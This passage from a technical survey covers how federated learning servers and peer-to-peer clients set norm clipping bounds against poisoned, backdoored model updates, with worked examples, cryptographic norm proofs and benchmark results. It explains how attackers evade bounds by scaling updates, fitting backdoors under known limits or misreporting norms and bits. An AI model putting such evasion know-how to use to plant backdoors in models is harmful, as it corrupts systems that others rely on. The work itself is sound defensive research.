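Suppose the honest norms among the ten updates later fall by half, to between 0.5 and 0.8, while the bound stays at 1.45. Three attackers who send updates with norms equal to the bound would then contribute 49% of the total norm, up from 33%. Halving the bound too would keep their share at 33%.

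Guo and colleagues analyse their method's convergence and report that, on four public datasets with heterogeneous client data, it cut attack success rates by an average of 84.23% compared with existing defences. This result supports adjusting the bound against colluding attackers, but the average is taken across several defences and doesn't isolate the benefit over a well-chosen fixed bound.

*Meta Federated Learning* sets the bound to the smallest norm in the round, so every update has the same length after clipping. In the example, this bound is 1.0, and the attackers' share falls to 30%, but honest updates lose 23% of their total length, compared with 2% under the median. A single attacker can also nearly stop training by sending an update of almost zero length.

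Yuan and colleagues use a much looser rule. After filtering, their server computes the mean and standard deviation of each parameter across the accepted clients. It adds three standard deviations to each mean and uses the norm of the resulting vector as the bound. If the accepted updates average nearly zero, the bound is about three times their typical norm. It would then rarely affect honest clients, but an attacker who passed the filter could send an update about three times as long as theirs.

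### Clipping a set number of the largest updates

Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC) sets the bound from the number of attackers the server wants to tolerate. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, the published version of their 2024 paper, propose it as a step before robust aggregation. If the server wants to tolerate up to $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, it computes

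$$k = \left\lfloor 2\,\frac{f}{n}\,(n-f)\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. It then clips the $k$ largest updates to the norm of the next largest. With $n = 10$ and $f = 3$, the formula gives 4.2, so $k$ is 4. In the example, the server clips the updates with norms 10, 9, 8 and 1.6 to the fifth-largest norm, 1.5. The result depends on the choice of $f$:

| Assumed attackers $f$ | Updates clipped $k$ | Bound |
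|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 |

Assuming one attacker when there are three leaves the bound at 9, which is almost useless. Overestimating the number of attackers does little harm here. ARC clips at least $f$ updates but never more than half of them, so its bound approaches the median as $f$ approaches half of $n$. With a small $f$ and no attackers, ARC clips less than a median bound does. For example, with only the seven honest clients and $f = 1$, it shortens only the longest update, from 1.6 to 1.5.

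ARC is meant to preserve the guarantee of robust aggregation rules that, as explained earlier, fixed clipping breaks. Formally, a rule $F$ has this guarantee, for some constant $\kappa$, if every group $S$ of $n-f$ updates with mean $\bar\Delta_S$ satisfies

$$\lVert F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n) - \bar\Delta_S\rVert^2 \le \kappa \times \text{average over } S \text{ of } \lVert\Delta_i - \bar\Delta_S\rVert^2$$

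The server doesn't know which group is honest, so the inequality must hold for every group of that size.

Allouah and colleagues show that with a fixed bound, the guarantee fails for every value of $\kappa$. In the earlier example of identical honest updates, the right-hand side is zero, but clipping shortens the updates, so the error is greater than zero.

ARC avoids this because it always leaves at least one update in every group of $n-f$ unclipped. If all the honest updates are identical, the bound can't be lower than their common norm, so they stay as they are. In general, Allouah and colleagues prove that adding ARC changes the constant from $\kappa$ to at most

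$$\kappa + \frac{2f}{n-2f}$$

This is no more than three times the original constant, since $\kappa$ can't be smaller than $f/(n-2f)$.

The key lemma in the ARC proof also covers a median bound, because clipping at the median leaves at least half of the updates unchanged. For the median, the constant increases by at most $n/(n-2f)$. With ten clients and one attacker, this limit is 1.25, compared with 0.25 for ARC. Neither result applies directly to FLAME, because the lemma requires a robust aggregation rule after clipping and FLAME averages the clipped updates.

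Allouah and colleagues also prove that with ARC, the combined update is never longer than the longest honest update. This bound should restrain an attack that scales up its updates, but it doesn't prevent a backdoor that works with updates no longer than honest ones.

They tested ARC against five attacks meant to reduce the model's overall accuracy, but not against backdoors. The attacks include reversing the direction of the honest average, training on wrong labels and copying one honest client so that its data count for too much. On MNIST with very heterogeneous data and three attackers among 13 clients, a fixed bound of 2 helped against reversed updates but failed against wrong labels.

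Allouah and colleagues tested ARC against these attacks with one attacker among 17 clients on very heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data. For a robust rule called the geometric median, ARC raised accuracy under the worst of the five attacks from 16% to 60%, compared with 70% for ordinary training without an attacker. The benefit depended on a good starting model. On MNIST, when they multiplied the initial parameters by five, accuracy was about 10% with or without ARC.

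### How many attackers each rule allows

The next table gives the bound for the original ten updates and each rule's assumption about the number of attackers.

| Rule | Bound | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 1.45 | Attackers send fewer than half of the updates in a round |
| Guo and colleagues | Changes during training | The abstract gives no maximum |
| Smallest norm, in *Meta Federated Learning* | 1.0 | One honest client is enough to keep the bound from exceeding honest norms, but one attacker can lower it |
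| Trimmed average, in *FTA* | 3.14 or 1.45 | The server drops at least as many large updates as there are attackers |
| ARC | 1.5 with $f = 3$ | The number of attackers is at most $f$, which is less than half of the clients |

Yuan and colleagues also assume an honest majority. If their filter identifies more than half of the clients as attackers, the server ignores the result as unrealistic.

These limits apply to the clients in each round, but an attacker controls a share of the whole population. If 30% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients at random, at least half of those picked will be malicious in about 15% of rounds. With 10% malicious, this happens in about one round in 600. FLAME uses no information from earlier rounds, so one such round can expose the model to a scaled attack. Picking more clients per round makes a malicious half much less likely.

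Nguyen and colleagues tested rounds that varied from 60 to 90 clients, drawn from a population of 100, and backdoor success was 0% in every round. Only 25 of the 100 clients were malicious, however, so attackers could never make up more than 42% of a round.

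## Setting a bound when the server cannot see individual updates

Many federated systems hide each client's update from the server, because an update can reveal a lot about the client's data. In tests of *PVBRF-ID*, an attacker who could read the updates produced estimates of each site's mix of traffic types that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true mix. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates, but it also hides the individual norms that the server needs for clipping.

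### Masks that cancel in the sum

The first practical protocol, SecAgg, dates from 2017, and *DisAgg* (2026) describes how it works. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels when the server adds the two together. If $m_{ij}$ is the mask that clients $i$ and $j$ share, client $i$ sends

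$$y_i = \Delta_i + \sum_{j>i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} m_{ij} \pmod p$$

where "mod $p$" means that the numbers wrap around at $p$, as hours do on a clock. Suppose three clients have a one-parameter model, $p$ is 100, and the masks are 35 for clients 1 and 2, 80 for clients 1 and 3, and 51 for clients 2 and 3.

| Client | Update | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 + 35 + 80 = 119 | 19 |
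| 2 | 7 | 7 − 35 + 51 = 23 | 23 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 − 80 − 51 = −129 | 71 |

The numbers the clients send add up to 113, which wraps around to 13, the sum of the three updates. Each number on its own looks random. In a real model, clients round every parameter to a whole number and add a separate mask to each one, generating the masks from a short shared seed.

If client 3 disconnects before sending its update, its masks with the other two clients no longer cancel. The server then has to collect pieces of the missing seeds from the remaining clients. Because every pair of clients shares a mask, this work grows with the square of the number of clients, so a later version, SecAgg+, has each client share masks with only a few others. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains that each client also adds a private mask in case its update is only late. Otherwise, the server could use the recovered seeds to read the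 update when it arrived.

### What the server can no longer do

Suppose client 3 is malicious and its update is 60 instead of 2. It sends 29 instead of 71, which looks no more suspicious. The server learns that the total is 71, but not whether one client contributed most of it. It therefore can't clip the malicious update, compare its direction with those of the other updates or compute a median norm as FLAME does.

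The server could still clip the sum of the updates, but this would shrink the honest and malicious parts by the same factor and leave the attacker's share unchanged. The server could also ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client would ignore the request.

### Proving that an update is small

In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues have clients clip their own updates and then prove that the result is within the bound. The server can check this proof without seeing the contents of the update, and it rejects any update without a valid proof.

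The method relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. To commit to a parameter value $w$, a client picks a random number $r$ and sends

$$c = g^{w} h^{r}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group in which recovering an exponent is believed to be very hard. The server can't work out $w$ from $c$, and the client can't later claim to have committed to another value. Multiplying two commitments adds the values inside them:

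$$g^{w_1}h^{r_1} \cdot g^{w_2}h^{r_2} = g^{w_1+w_2}h^{r_1+r_2}$$

The random numbers serve as the masks. The server multiplies all the clients' commitments together and learns only the total of the random numbers, so it can open the sum but not the individual values. Each client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that the committed values satisfy the bound without revealing anything else about them.

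The bound can apply to each coordinate separately or to the overall norm. To limit each coordinate, the client proves that every value lies in an allowed range. To limit the overall norm, it also commits to the square of each value and proves that the squares are correct and that their sum is below $M^2$.

Bounding the overall norm requires both checks because the arithmetic wraps around. In a toy system that wraps at 101, the squares of the update (10, 1) add up to 101, which wraps to 0, so a client could pass off an update of norm about 10 as one of norm 0. If each coordinate must also be no larger than the bound of 3, the squares can't add up to more than 18, so they never wrap.

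### Limiting the norm or each coordinate

A limit on each coordinate allows a longer update if the client spreads its changes across the whole model. With $d$ parameters and a limit of $B$ on each, the norm can reach $B\sqrt{d}$. In Lycklama and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, a coordinate limit of 0.01 stopped a backdoor in a model with 44,426 parameters. That limit allows a norm of up to 2.1, about twice the norm bound of 1.0 that also stopped the backdoor.

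A norm bound is more suitable than a coordinate limit when honest clients make large changes to a few parameters, as they may when they train on rare words. It lets a client concentrate its whole change in those parameters. A coordinate limit would cut the large changes but not the small ones, which would alter the direction of the update.

Coordinate limits take much less work to check, however, because the server can test a random sample of coordinates. It chooses the sample after the client has committed to all its values, so the client can't prepare for it. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a successful attack must exceed the limit in at least 0.5% of coordinates. For a model with 262,000 parameters, checking about 3,700 of them would miss such an attack only once in a hundred million times.

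They tested this assumption with an attacker who scaled up only the largest changes. On CIFAR-10, the attack failed completely when it scaled 2% of the parameters or fewer, and on the digits it also needed more than 2% to succeed. They acknowledge that an attack on very few parameters remains possible in theory. Sampling doesn't work for the norm, because a single unchecked coordinate could make the sum of squares wrap around.

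### The cost of the proofs

Proving a norm bound on an update with 262,000 parameters took a powerful client 157 seconds and a weaker one 514 seconds. Each client had to upload 75 MB, 72 times as much as an unprotected update, and the server needed about 20 seconds to check each proof.

The next table shows the resources needed to train a 273,000-parameter CIFAR-10 model with 48 clients. Lycklama and colleagues estimated the times for the two full proofs from smaller-scale measurements.

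| Method | Time per round | Upload compared with secure aggregation | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 21 s | 1× | 86% |
| Norm bound, full proof | 2,250 s | 36× | 85% |
| Norm bound, compressed update | 208 s | 5× | 82% |
| Coordinate limit, full proof | 2,216 s | 24× | 85% |
| Coordinate limit, random sample | 131 s | 24× | 85% |

The compressed version trains only 40,000 combinations of the parameters, which shortens the proof but lowers accuracy by 4 points. Checking adds relatively less time when training itself is slow. For a text model with 818,000 parameters, checking a random sample made each round only 1.3 times as long.

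Proof time and upload size grow in proportion to the number of parameters. At the same rate, a full norm proof for the 17 million parameters that clients trained in the LLaMA2 experiments described earlier would take a powerful client almost three hours per round and require an upload of nearly 5 GB.

Newer proofs are cheaper, especially for the norm. Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, use the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. If an update's squared norm is at most $M^2$, the client can find whole numbers $a_1$ to $a_4$ such that

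$$M^2 = \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2$$

For the update (2, 3) and a bound of 5, the squared bound minus the squared norm is 25 − 13 = 12, which can be written as a sum of four squares, 9 + 1 + 1 + 1. If the update were longer than the bound, the difference would be negative and could not be a sum of squares. The client therefore only has to prove that one equation holds and pass a rough check that no number is large enough to wrap around.

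This makes the norm proof faster than the coordinate proof, when it is usually slower. With about 16,000 parameters, the norm proof took 2 seconds on one processor thread and the coordinate proof took 6. Proving that the client had encrypted its update correctly took another 7 seconds. The upload was 660 KB, or about 40 bytes per parameter, compared with almost 290 bytes for a norm bound in RoFL.

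Armadillo can also remove a malicious client and finish the round. According to Ma and colleagues, a RoFL server must abandon the round once it detects a malicious client, so an attacker can easily disrupt training. Armadillo needs three exchanges of messages between server and clients, whereas the best earlier system that can remove malicious clients and finish the round needs 9 to 13 for a thousand clients. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and consider large language models out of scope. They leave the choice of bound to whoever runs the training.

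### Which backdoors a verified bound stops

Lycklama and colleagues tested norm bounds on two tasks. On handwritten digits, they used the same 3,383 writers as Sun and colleagues, with 30 writers per round, and the attacker again tried to have some writers' 7s labelled as 1s. On CIFAR-10, they used 40 of 100 clients per round, and the attacker tried to have green cars labelled as birds. One malicious client took part in every round.

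| Effect of the bound | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Slows honest learning unnecessarily | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Stops the backdoor with hardly any loss of accuracy | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Lets the backdoor in | 10 | 30 |

Without a bound, the backdoor worked more than 95% of the time on the digit dataset and more than 80% on CIFAR-10. At the bounds in the middle row, three attacks designed for a known bound failed, including one that simulated several future rounds of training to find an update that would persist through those rounds.

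Clipping was less effective against backdoors that targeted rare inputs. The attacker tried to make the model read 7s with a bar through the middle as 1s, and label photographs of one airline's planes as trucks. Under a bound that kept the ordinary backdoors below 10% success, these backdoors reached 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. An attacker who appeared in only one round failed even with rare inputs.

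An attacker can also make common inputs rare by adding an artificial pattern. When Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern to the attacked images, backdoor success rose by more than 85 points on the digits and 25 on CIFAR-10. This helps explain why clipping did so little against the fixed patch in Dao and colleagues' benchmark. Clipping can still work against an added pattern, though, since a bound of 3 stopped most of Naseri and colleagues' corner-pixel backdoor.

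Backdoors also succeeded more often when there were more attackers. On the digits, the ordinary backdoor's success rate stayed near zero with two malicious clients among 30 but exceeded 50% with eight. On CIFAR-10, the rate passed 50% only when 20 of the 40 clients were malicious. Proofs can't prevent this, because every malicious update is within the bound.

### Choosing the bound from reported norms

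Lycklama and colleagues recommend adjusting the bound during training to follow the norms of honest clients' updates. Clients report their update norms to the server, which sets the bound to 1.5 times the median. This stopped the ordinary backdoors without slowing training. The bound ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on the digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10.

The median norm on the digits was therefore between 0.16 and 0.57. Sun and colleagues' bound of 3 would have been at least five times that median, although both experiments used the same writers and the same number of clients per round. Lycklama and colleagues started from a partly trained model, and other training settings may also have differed. A bound from one experiment can therefore be wrong for another, even on the same data.

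They chose 1.5 because they argue that using the median itself would discard half of the updates. That would be true if clients sent their updates unclipped, but honest clients in their system clip before sending, so a median bound would only shorten the updates that exceed it, as it does in FLAME.

The server doesn't verify the reported norms and relies on the median to limit the effect of false ones. In the earlier example with seven honest clients and three attackers, the bound rises from 1.95 to 2.18 when the attackers report very large false norms.

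*SLVR* (2025) has several machines jointly compute the norms, sort them and find the median, although none of the machines can read the updates. The bound is again a multiple of the median. Because the method doesn't rely on reported norms, attackers can't misstate theirs, but they can still influence the bound by sending updates with large norms.

The server can also estimate the honest norm from its own root data. In *PVBRF-ID*, two servers train on a small clean dataset and accept an update only if its norm is at most 3.5 times the norm of their own update. In six rounds without an attack, the median honest update had 1.22 times the servers' norm, and the largest had 2.07 times. The limit can therefore accept unusually large updates from honest sites, but it also lets an attacker send an update nearly three times as long as a typical honest one. An optional step clips accepted updates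 to the servers' own norm, which would shorten most honest updates. The experiments simulated this step without the cryptography it would need.

SLVR and PVBRF-ID split the work between servers that must not share the data they hold with each other. Lycklama and colleagues report that companies have struggled to set this up, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers.

### Tracking a quantile with one bit per client

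A server can track the norms of clients' updates without learning any individual norm. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019), each client reports one bit, which is 1 if its update's norm before clipping is at most the current bound and 0 otherwise. The server needs only the sum of these bits, so clients can mask them as they would any other number.

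Let $\bar b_t$ be the share of clients that report 1, and $\gamma$ the share that the server wants, such as 0.5 for the median. The next bound is

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\, e^{-\eta(\bar b_t - \gamma)}$$

where $\eta$ controls the speed and is 0.2 in the experiments. If too many norms are below the bound, the bound falls, and if too few are, it rises.

Suppose ten clients have norms of 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 1.9, the bound is 2.0 and the target is 0.5. All ten report 1, so the new bound is

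$$2.0 \times e^{-0.2(1.0-0.5)} = 2.0 \times 0.905 = 1.81$$

In the next round, the client with norm 1.9 reports 0 and the other nine report 1:

$$1.81 \times e^{-0.2(0.9-0.5)} = 1.81 \times 0.923 = 1.67$$

If the norms stay the same, the bound keeps falling until it is between 1.4 and 1.5, where half of the clients report 1.

Andrew and colleagues designed the method for differential privacy, where the noise must grow with the bound. Their experiments include no malicious clients. They also add a little noise to the count of bits, but this rarely changes the next bound by more than 2%. They start with a bound of 0.1 because a low start causes little harm. If the server clips every update, the bound grows tenfold in about 25 rounds.

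The norms of honest updates ranged from 0.22 to 135 across the six tasks tested. Tracking the median norm did about as well as the best fixed bound on five tasks. On the sixth, predicting the tags of questions on a programming website, it scored 51.5, compared with 56.1 for the best fixed bound.

These results are too favourable as evidence for a defence, because Andrew and colleagues tried server learning rates up to ten times the original for each bound and kept the best one. A higher rate also increases the attacker's effect on the model.

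### How far false bits can move the bound

Malicious clients can lie about their bits. If they make up a share $\delta$ of the clients and always report 0, the bound settles where a share

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\delta}$$

of the honest norms are below it. If they always report 1, that share is $(\gamma-\delta)/(1-\delta)$. The table shows where the bound settles among the honest norms for two targets.

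| Malicious share | Target 0.5, all report 0 | Target 0.5, all report 1 | Target 0.9, all report 0 | Target 0.9, all report 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53rd percentile | 47th | 95th | 89th |
| 10% | 56th | 44th | Largest honest norm | 89th |
| 30% | 71st | 29th | No limit | 86th |

With a median target, attackers who report false bits have a modest effect on the bound. In the example with seven honest clients and three attackers, they can hold it between 1.4 and 1.5 or between 1.1 and 1.2, much the same range as in FLAME. A target of 0.9 is much weaker. If 20% of clients always report 0, the bound rises by at least 2% every round and grows tenfold in about 115 rounds. With a low target, attackers who always report 1 can push the bound towards zero and stop training.

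With a target of 0.5, the bound can't change by more than about 10% in one round, even if every selected client is malicious. This is an advantage over FLAME, where a single round with a malicious majority can raise the bound to any level.

That protection depends on each report being either 0 or 1. In a round of 100 clients with masked reports, one attacker could send −1,000 instead, which would lower the average by 10 and multiply the bound by more than 7. A range proof on each bit would prevent this and add little overhead. The clients must also prove that their updates are within the bound, because they do the clipping themselves in Andrew and colleagues' method.

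The target quantile is hard to choose even when clients report honestly. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which clipping at a fixed quantile leaves a permanent bias, and shows that changing the quantile during training can control the bias. Raising the target towards 1 to reduce the bias would clip fewer honest updates, but a smaller group of lying clients could then push the bound up without limit.

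## Separate bounds in networks without a server

Peer-to-peer federated learning has no server to set a clipping bound, so each client has to protect its own model. A client receives updates only from its direct neighbours in the network. But it knows that its own update is honest, so it can apply a loose bound to that update and a tight one to the updates it receives.

### How clients train without a server

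A server can break down, become a bottleneck or misuse the clients' trust, and peer-to-peer designs remove it. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, describe a typical round. Client $i$ trains its model on its own data, sends the resulting model $w_i$ to its neighbours and receives theirs. It then computes its next model as

$$w_i^{\text{next}} = s\,w_i + (1-s)\times\text{average of the neighbours' models}$$

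where $s$ is the weight the client gives to itself. At $s = 0.5$, its own model counts as much as all its neighbours' models together, and at $s = 1$ it trains alone. Each client ends up with its own final model. Cooperation is worth a lot: on the MNIST digits, the least accurate client misclassified 29% of test images when clients trained alone and 10% when they averaged their models.

A malicious client can send a different model to each neighbour. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* that the danger therefore depends on how much weight attackers hold at each honest client, not on the malicious share of the whole network. If 3 of 60 clients are malicious, an honest client with 12 neighbours may be connected to all three or to none.

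### One bound for every update

Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, first tried ordinary norm clipping. Their 60 clients trained on EMNIST digits, each with the same mix of digits, and exchanged updates instead of whole models. The clients formed a small-world network, with 12 neighbours each on average and a few long-range links between distant parts of the network.

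Six malicious clients held well-connected positions, which the attacker chose with PageRank, a measure of a node's importance in a network. In the standard version of the attack, each malicious client adds a trigger to half of its training images, labels them with the target class and multiplies its update by 10. Every honest client clipped all the updates that went into its model, including its own.

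| Bound on neighbours' updates | Bound on own update | Backdoor success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | About 100% | High |
| 1 | 1 | Approached 100% | Small loss |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Approached 100% | Small loss |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 40% | Large loss |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Not reported | The model did not converge |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 96% |

No single bound in the table both stopped the backdoor and kept the model accurate. The last row shows the results of Syros and colleagues' remedy after 200 rounds. With half as many attackers and no defence, clean accuracy on the same task was 97%, so the remedy probably lowered it by about one percentage point. They also tried discarding the highest and lowest value of each parameter before averaging, but the backdoor still succeeded every time.

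### What the second bound changes

With one bound for everyone, a malicious neighbour can push a client's model as hard as the client itself can. As explained earlier, tightening the bound below the norms of honest updates doesn't help with this, because it shrinks both pushes equally. Two bounds break the tie. Let $M_o$ be the bound on the client's own update and $M_n$ the bound on each of its $m$ neighbours' updates. If every update is at least as long as its bound and $k$ neighbours are malicious, the attackers' share of the total norm is

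$$\frac{kM_n}{M_o + mM_n}$$

When the two bounds are equal, this is $k/(m+1)$, the same fixed share as with a server. Lowering $M_n$ alone brings it towards zero. The next table applies the formula to a client that averages its own update with those of 12 neighbours, one of them malicious.

| Bounds | Largest push by the attacker | Largest push by the client itself | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
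| 1 for all | 0.077 | 0.077 | 7.7% |
| 0.1 for all | 0.0077 | 0.0077 | 7.7% |
| 0.1 for neighbours, 1 for itself | 0.0077 | 0.077 | 4.5% |

With separate bounds, it would take ten malicious neighbours to match the client's own contribution. The 11 honest neighbours together still contribute slightly more than the client (1.1 against 1), so the client continues to learn from their data. If $M_n$ were zero, the client would be safe from its neighbours but would be training alone.

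Syros and colleagues chose bounds of 0.1 and 1 after trying several values against their own attack, much as Sun and colleagues chose a bound of 3. Syros and colleagues don't report results for a single bound of 0.1 on all updates, so their experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the second bound.

They also tested the defence with heterogeneous data (a Dirichlet parameter of 1) and three malicious clients. The heterogeneous data already slowed the rise in clean accuracy, and clipping slowed it further, but the backdoor success rate was about zero within 100 rounds.

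### The first 50 rounds on CIFAR-10

Training on photographs needed a different clipping schedule. In a network of 30 clients training on CIFAR-10, accuracy hardly improved for about 50 rounds. Syros and colleagues attribute this to an agreement phase, in which the clients' models move in different directions and must reach a common starting point before averaging helps. Tight clipping could prevent the models from coming together, so they left it off until this phase ended. Since clipping was off, the slow start must have come from the network and the task.

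After the agreement phase, clients clipped their neighbours' updates but not their own. The defence contained the backdoor within 200 rounds, both with one malicious client and evenly divided data, and with three malicious clients and heterogeneous data. Tighter bounds reduced clean accuracy more. Syros and colleagues show these results as curves and don't state the accuracy at each bound.

During the 50 unclipped rounds, an attacker can send updates of any length. The malicious clients in this test didn't exploit this, because they poisoned only 0.5% of their data and didn't scale their updates. Syros and colleagues suggest that a looser bound would be enough against scaled updates. But a looser bound is little help to a client that doesn't know which attack to expect, since an attacker can choose not to scale.

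They also did not test an attacker who knows the two bounds, which they leave to future work. Such an attacker could train a backdoor to fit within the 0.1 bound from the start, as Sun and colleagues' attacker did with a server's bound.

### Why a client can trust its own update

An honest client knows which data it trained on and that it followed the training procedure, so its own update may be noisy or unrepresentative, but no attacker produced it. An ordinary server has no such update because it holds no data and does no training. Every update it receives comes from a client that might be malicious, so there is no reason to give any one of them a looser bound. A server with root data can produce a trusted update, as the two servers in PVBRF-ID do, but that data must represent every client's, whereas a client in a peer-to-peer network needs only a model that works for itself.

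He and colleagues connected five honest clients in a ring and added 11 malicious ones, so that one honest client had more malicious neighbours than honest ones. A rule that started from each client's own model kept working, while the geometric median and the trimmed mean, which treat all received models alike, failed. However, the honest clients all had similar data, and the attack aimed to ruin overall accuracy rather than plant a backdoor.

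A client can trust its update more than its model. The update contains what the client learned from its own data in the current round, while the model also contains what it has taken in from its neighbours since training began. If the model already contains part of a backdoor, a neighbour's poisoned model will look normal by comparison. Syros and colleagues' defence relies on the update, whereas most other peer-to-peer defences that limit or reject neighbours use the client's model as their reference.

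### Clipping relative to a client's own model

He and colleagues' rule is one of these. They call it ClippedGossip, and an earlier name, self-centred clipping, gave it the abbreviation SCCLIP. A client measures how far each neighbour's model lies from its own and clips that difference:

$$w_i^{\text{next}} = \sum_j W_{ij}\big(w_i + \text{clip}(w_j - w_i,\ \tau_i)\big)$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight client $i$ gives to client $j$, the weights add up to 1, and $\tau_i$ is the clipping bound. Suppose a client's one-parameter model is at 5 and its three neighbours' models are at 4.8, 5.5 and 25. With equal weights on all four models, plain averaging would move the client to 10.1. A bound of 0.5 leaves the first two neighbours' differences from the client at −0.2 and 0.5 but cuts the third from 20 to 0.5, so the client moves only to 5.2.

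To set the bound, each client sorts its neighbours by distance and leaves out the furthest ones, up to the largest share of weight that attackers could hold. The bound is a weighted root-mean-square distance to the rest. The client needs to know that largest share, but not which neighbours are malicious.

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of threshold matters. He and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 10 on MNIST, found similar accuracy and called the choice "not very sensitive". *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) calls the threshold a very sensitive parameter and objects that the rule behind the original theory requires knowing which clients are honest. He and colleagues tested three attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy, so their result provides little evidence about backdoors.

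Fang and colleagues tested SCCLIP against a backdoor, and the results varied widely between datasets. In the worst-affected honest client, the backdoor succeeded 1% of the time on MNIST and 2% of the time on data from phone sensors. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it succeeded 100% of the time, and the model's test error rose to 90%.

### The BackDFL benchmark

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) is the broadest test of clipping without a server. It compares 13 defences in a network of 20 clients, each with ten neighbours. Three clients (15%) were malicious and poisoned a quarter of their data. Each honest client gave half the weight to its own model, and in the main comparison the attack ran from round 30 to round 60. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs in 43 classes.

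The benchmark reports the backdoor success rate in the worst-affected honest client, a harsher measure than an average over clients. Of the three attacks, A3FL and IBA optimise their triggers, while Neurotoxin hides the backdoor in parameters that honest updates change little. In each cell below, the first figure is for evenly divided data and the second is for heterogeneous data (Dirichlet parameter 0.5).

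| Attack and dataset | Plain clipping | SCCLIP | ABALANCE | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, CIFAR-10 | 24.5% / 25.8% | 66.1% / 69.4% | 19.6% / 48.5% | 14.8% / 23.9% |
| Neurotoxin, traffic signs | 35.7% / 29.1% | 62.7% / 83.2% | 4.5% / 9.5% | 10.6% / 6.4% |
| A3FL, CIFAR-10 | 23.5% / 38.8% | 37.1% / 38.8% | 46.4% / 48.6% | 40.0% / 43.6% |
| A3FL, traffic signs | 58.2% / 52.7% | 67.2% / 89.8% | 4.8% / 7.4% | 4.7% / 36.4% |
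| IBA, CIFAR-10 | 78.5% / 84.0% | 80.9% / 81.0% | 90.4% / 91.2% | 87.4% / 88.2% |
| IBA, traffic signs | 80.6% / 74.6% | 58.8% / 86.6% | 8.2% / 37.0% | 10.0% / 67.9% |

Plain clipping kept clean accuracy high. Even the least accurate client scored about 85% on CIFAR-10 with evenly divided data, 78% to 79% with heterogeneous data, and 94% on traffic signs. How well clipping protected against backdoors depended on the attack, as in Dao and colleagues' benchmark with a server. Neurotoxin succeeded on between a quarter and just over a third of triggered images, but IBA succeeded on about 80%.

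The main comparison has no undefended baseline. A separate test on heterogeneous traffic-sign data, which appears to use the same A3FL attack, gives 58.4% for plain averaging. Clipping's 52.7% is slightly better than that, and SCCLIP's 89.8% is much worse than no defence.

With SCCLIP, the backdoor success rate averaged 68.5% over all 12 tests, the highest of the 13 defences. Bouchiha and colleagues conclude that clipping relative to a client's own model is not enough against adaptive triggers. Adaptive triggers can't be the whole explanation, because SCCLIP also did far worse than plain clipping against Neurotoxin, whose trigger doesn't adapt. A contaminated reference model or a badly chosen bound may be part of the reason. It is also unclear which version of SCCLIP Bouchiha and colleagues tested. Fang and colleagues describe it as shortening each received model until it is no longer than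 the client's own, which would leave a malicious model of ordinary length unchanged.

ABALANCE averaged 34.7%. Bouchiha and colleagues report an average of 34.1% for FLAME, but the 12 FLAME results in their table average 36.2%, which would put it slightly behind ABALANCE. Both methods' averages depend heavily on the traffic-sign results. On CIFAR-10 alone, plain clipping averaged 46%, better than FLAME's 50% and ABALANCE's 57%.

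IBA succeeded at least 67.7% of the time against every defence on CIFAR-10. Several of the same defences held its success rate below 10% on evenly divided traffic-sign data, so Bouchiha and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to the dataset, whose classes a model separates less clearly. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers can fool even an honestly trained CIFAR-10 model, so much of IBA's success may not depend on malicious updates.

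The shape of the network also affected how well clipping worked. In tests with Neurotoxin on HAR, a dataset of phone sensor readings labelled with six human activities, plain clipping brought the backdoor under control within 24 rounds when the clients formed a ring, but had not done so after 50 rounds in networks with many shortcuts. Bouchiha and colleagues didn't test separate bounds for neighbours and for the client itself, so that defence remains untested against A3FL and IBA.

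### How ABALANCE sets its threshold

A client sees only its neighbourhood, and as *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) explains, this is why researchers developed a separate family of defences that filter neighbours by similarity. Fang and colleagues' BALANCE is one of them. A client accepts a neighbour's model only if

$$\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa\lambda(t)}\,\lVert w_i\rVert$$

and ignores it otherwise. The constant $\gamma$ sets the starting limit, $\lambda(t)$ grows with the round number $t$, and $\kappa$ controls how fast the limit tightens. Fang and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.3$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\lambda(t) = t/T$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds, so the permitted distance fell from 30% of the client's own norm to 11%. If $\gamma$ is too large, malicious models get in, and if $\kappa$ is too large, the client rejects honest ones.

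Bouchiha and colleagues replaced this fixed schedule with a threshold computed from the neighbours' models, and called the result ABALANCE:

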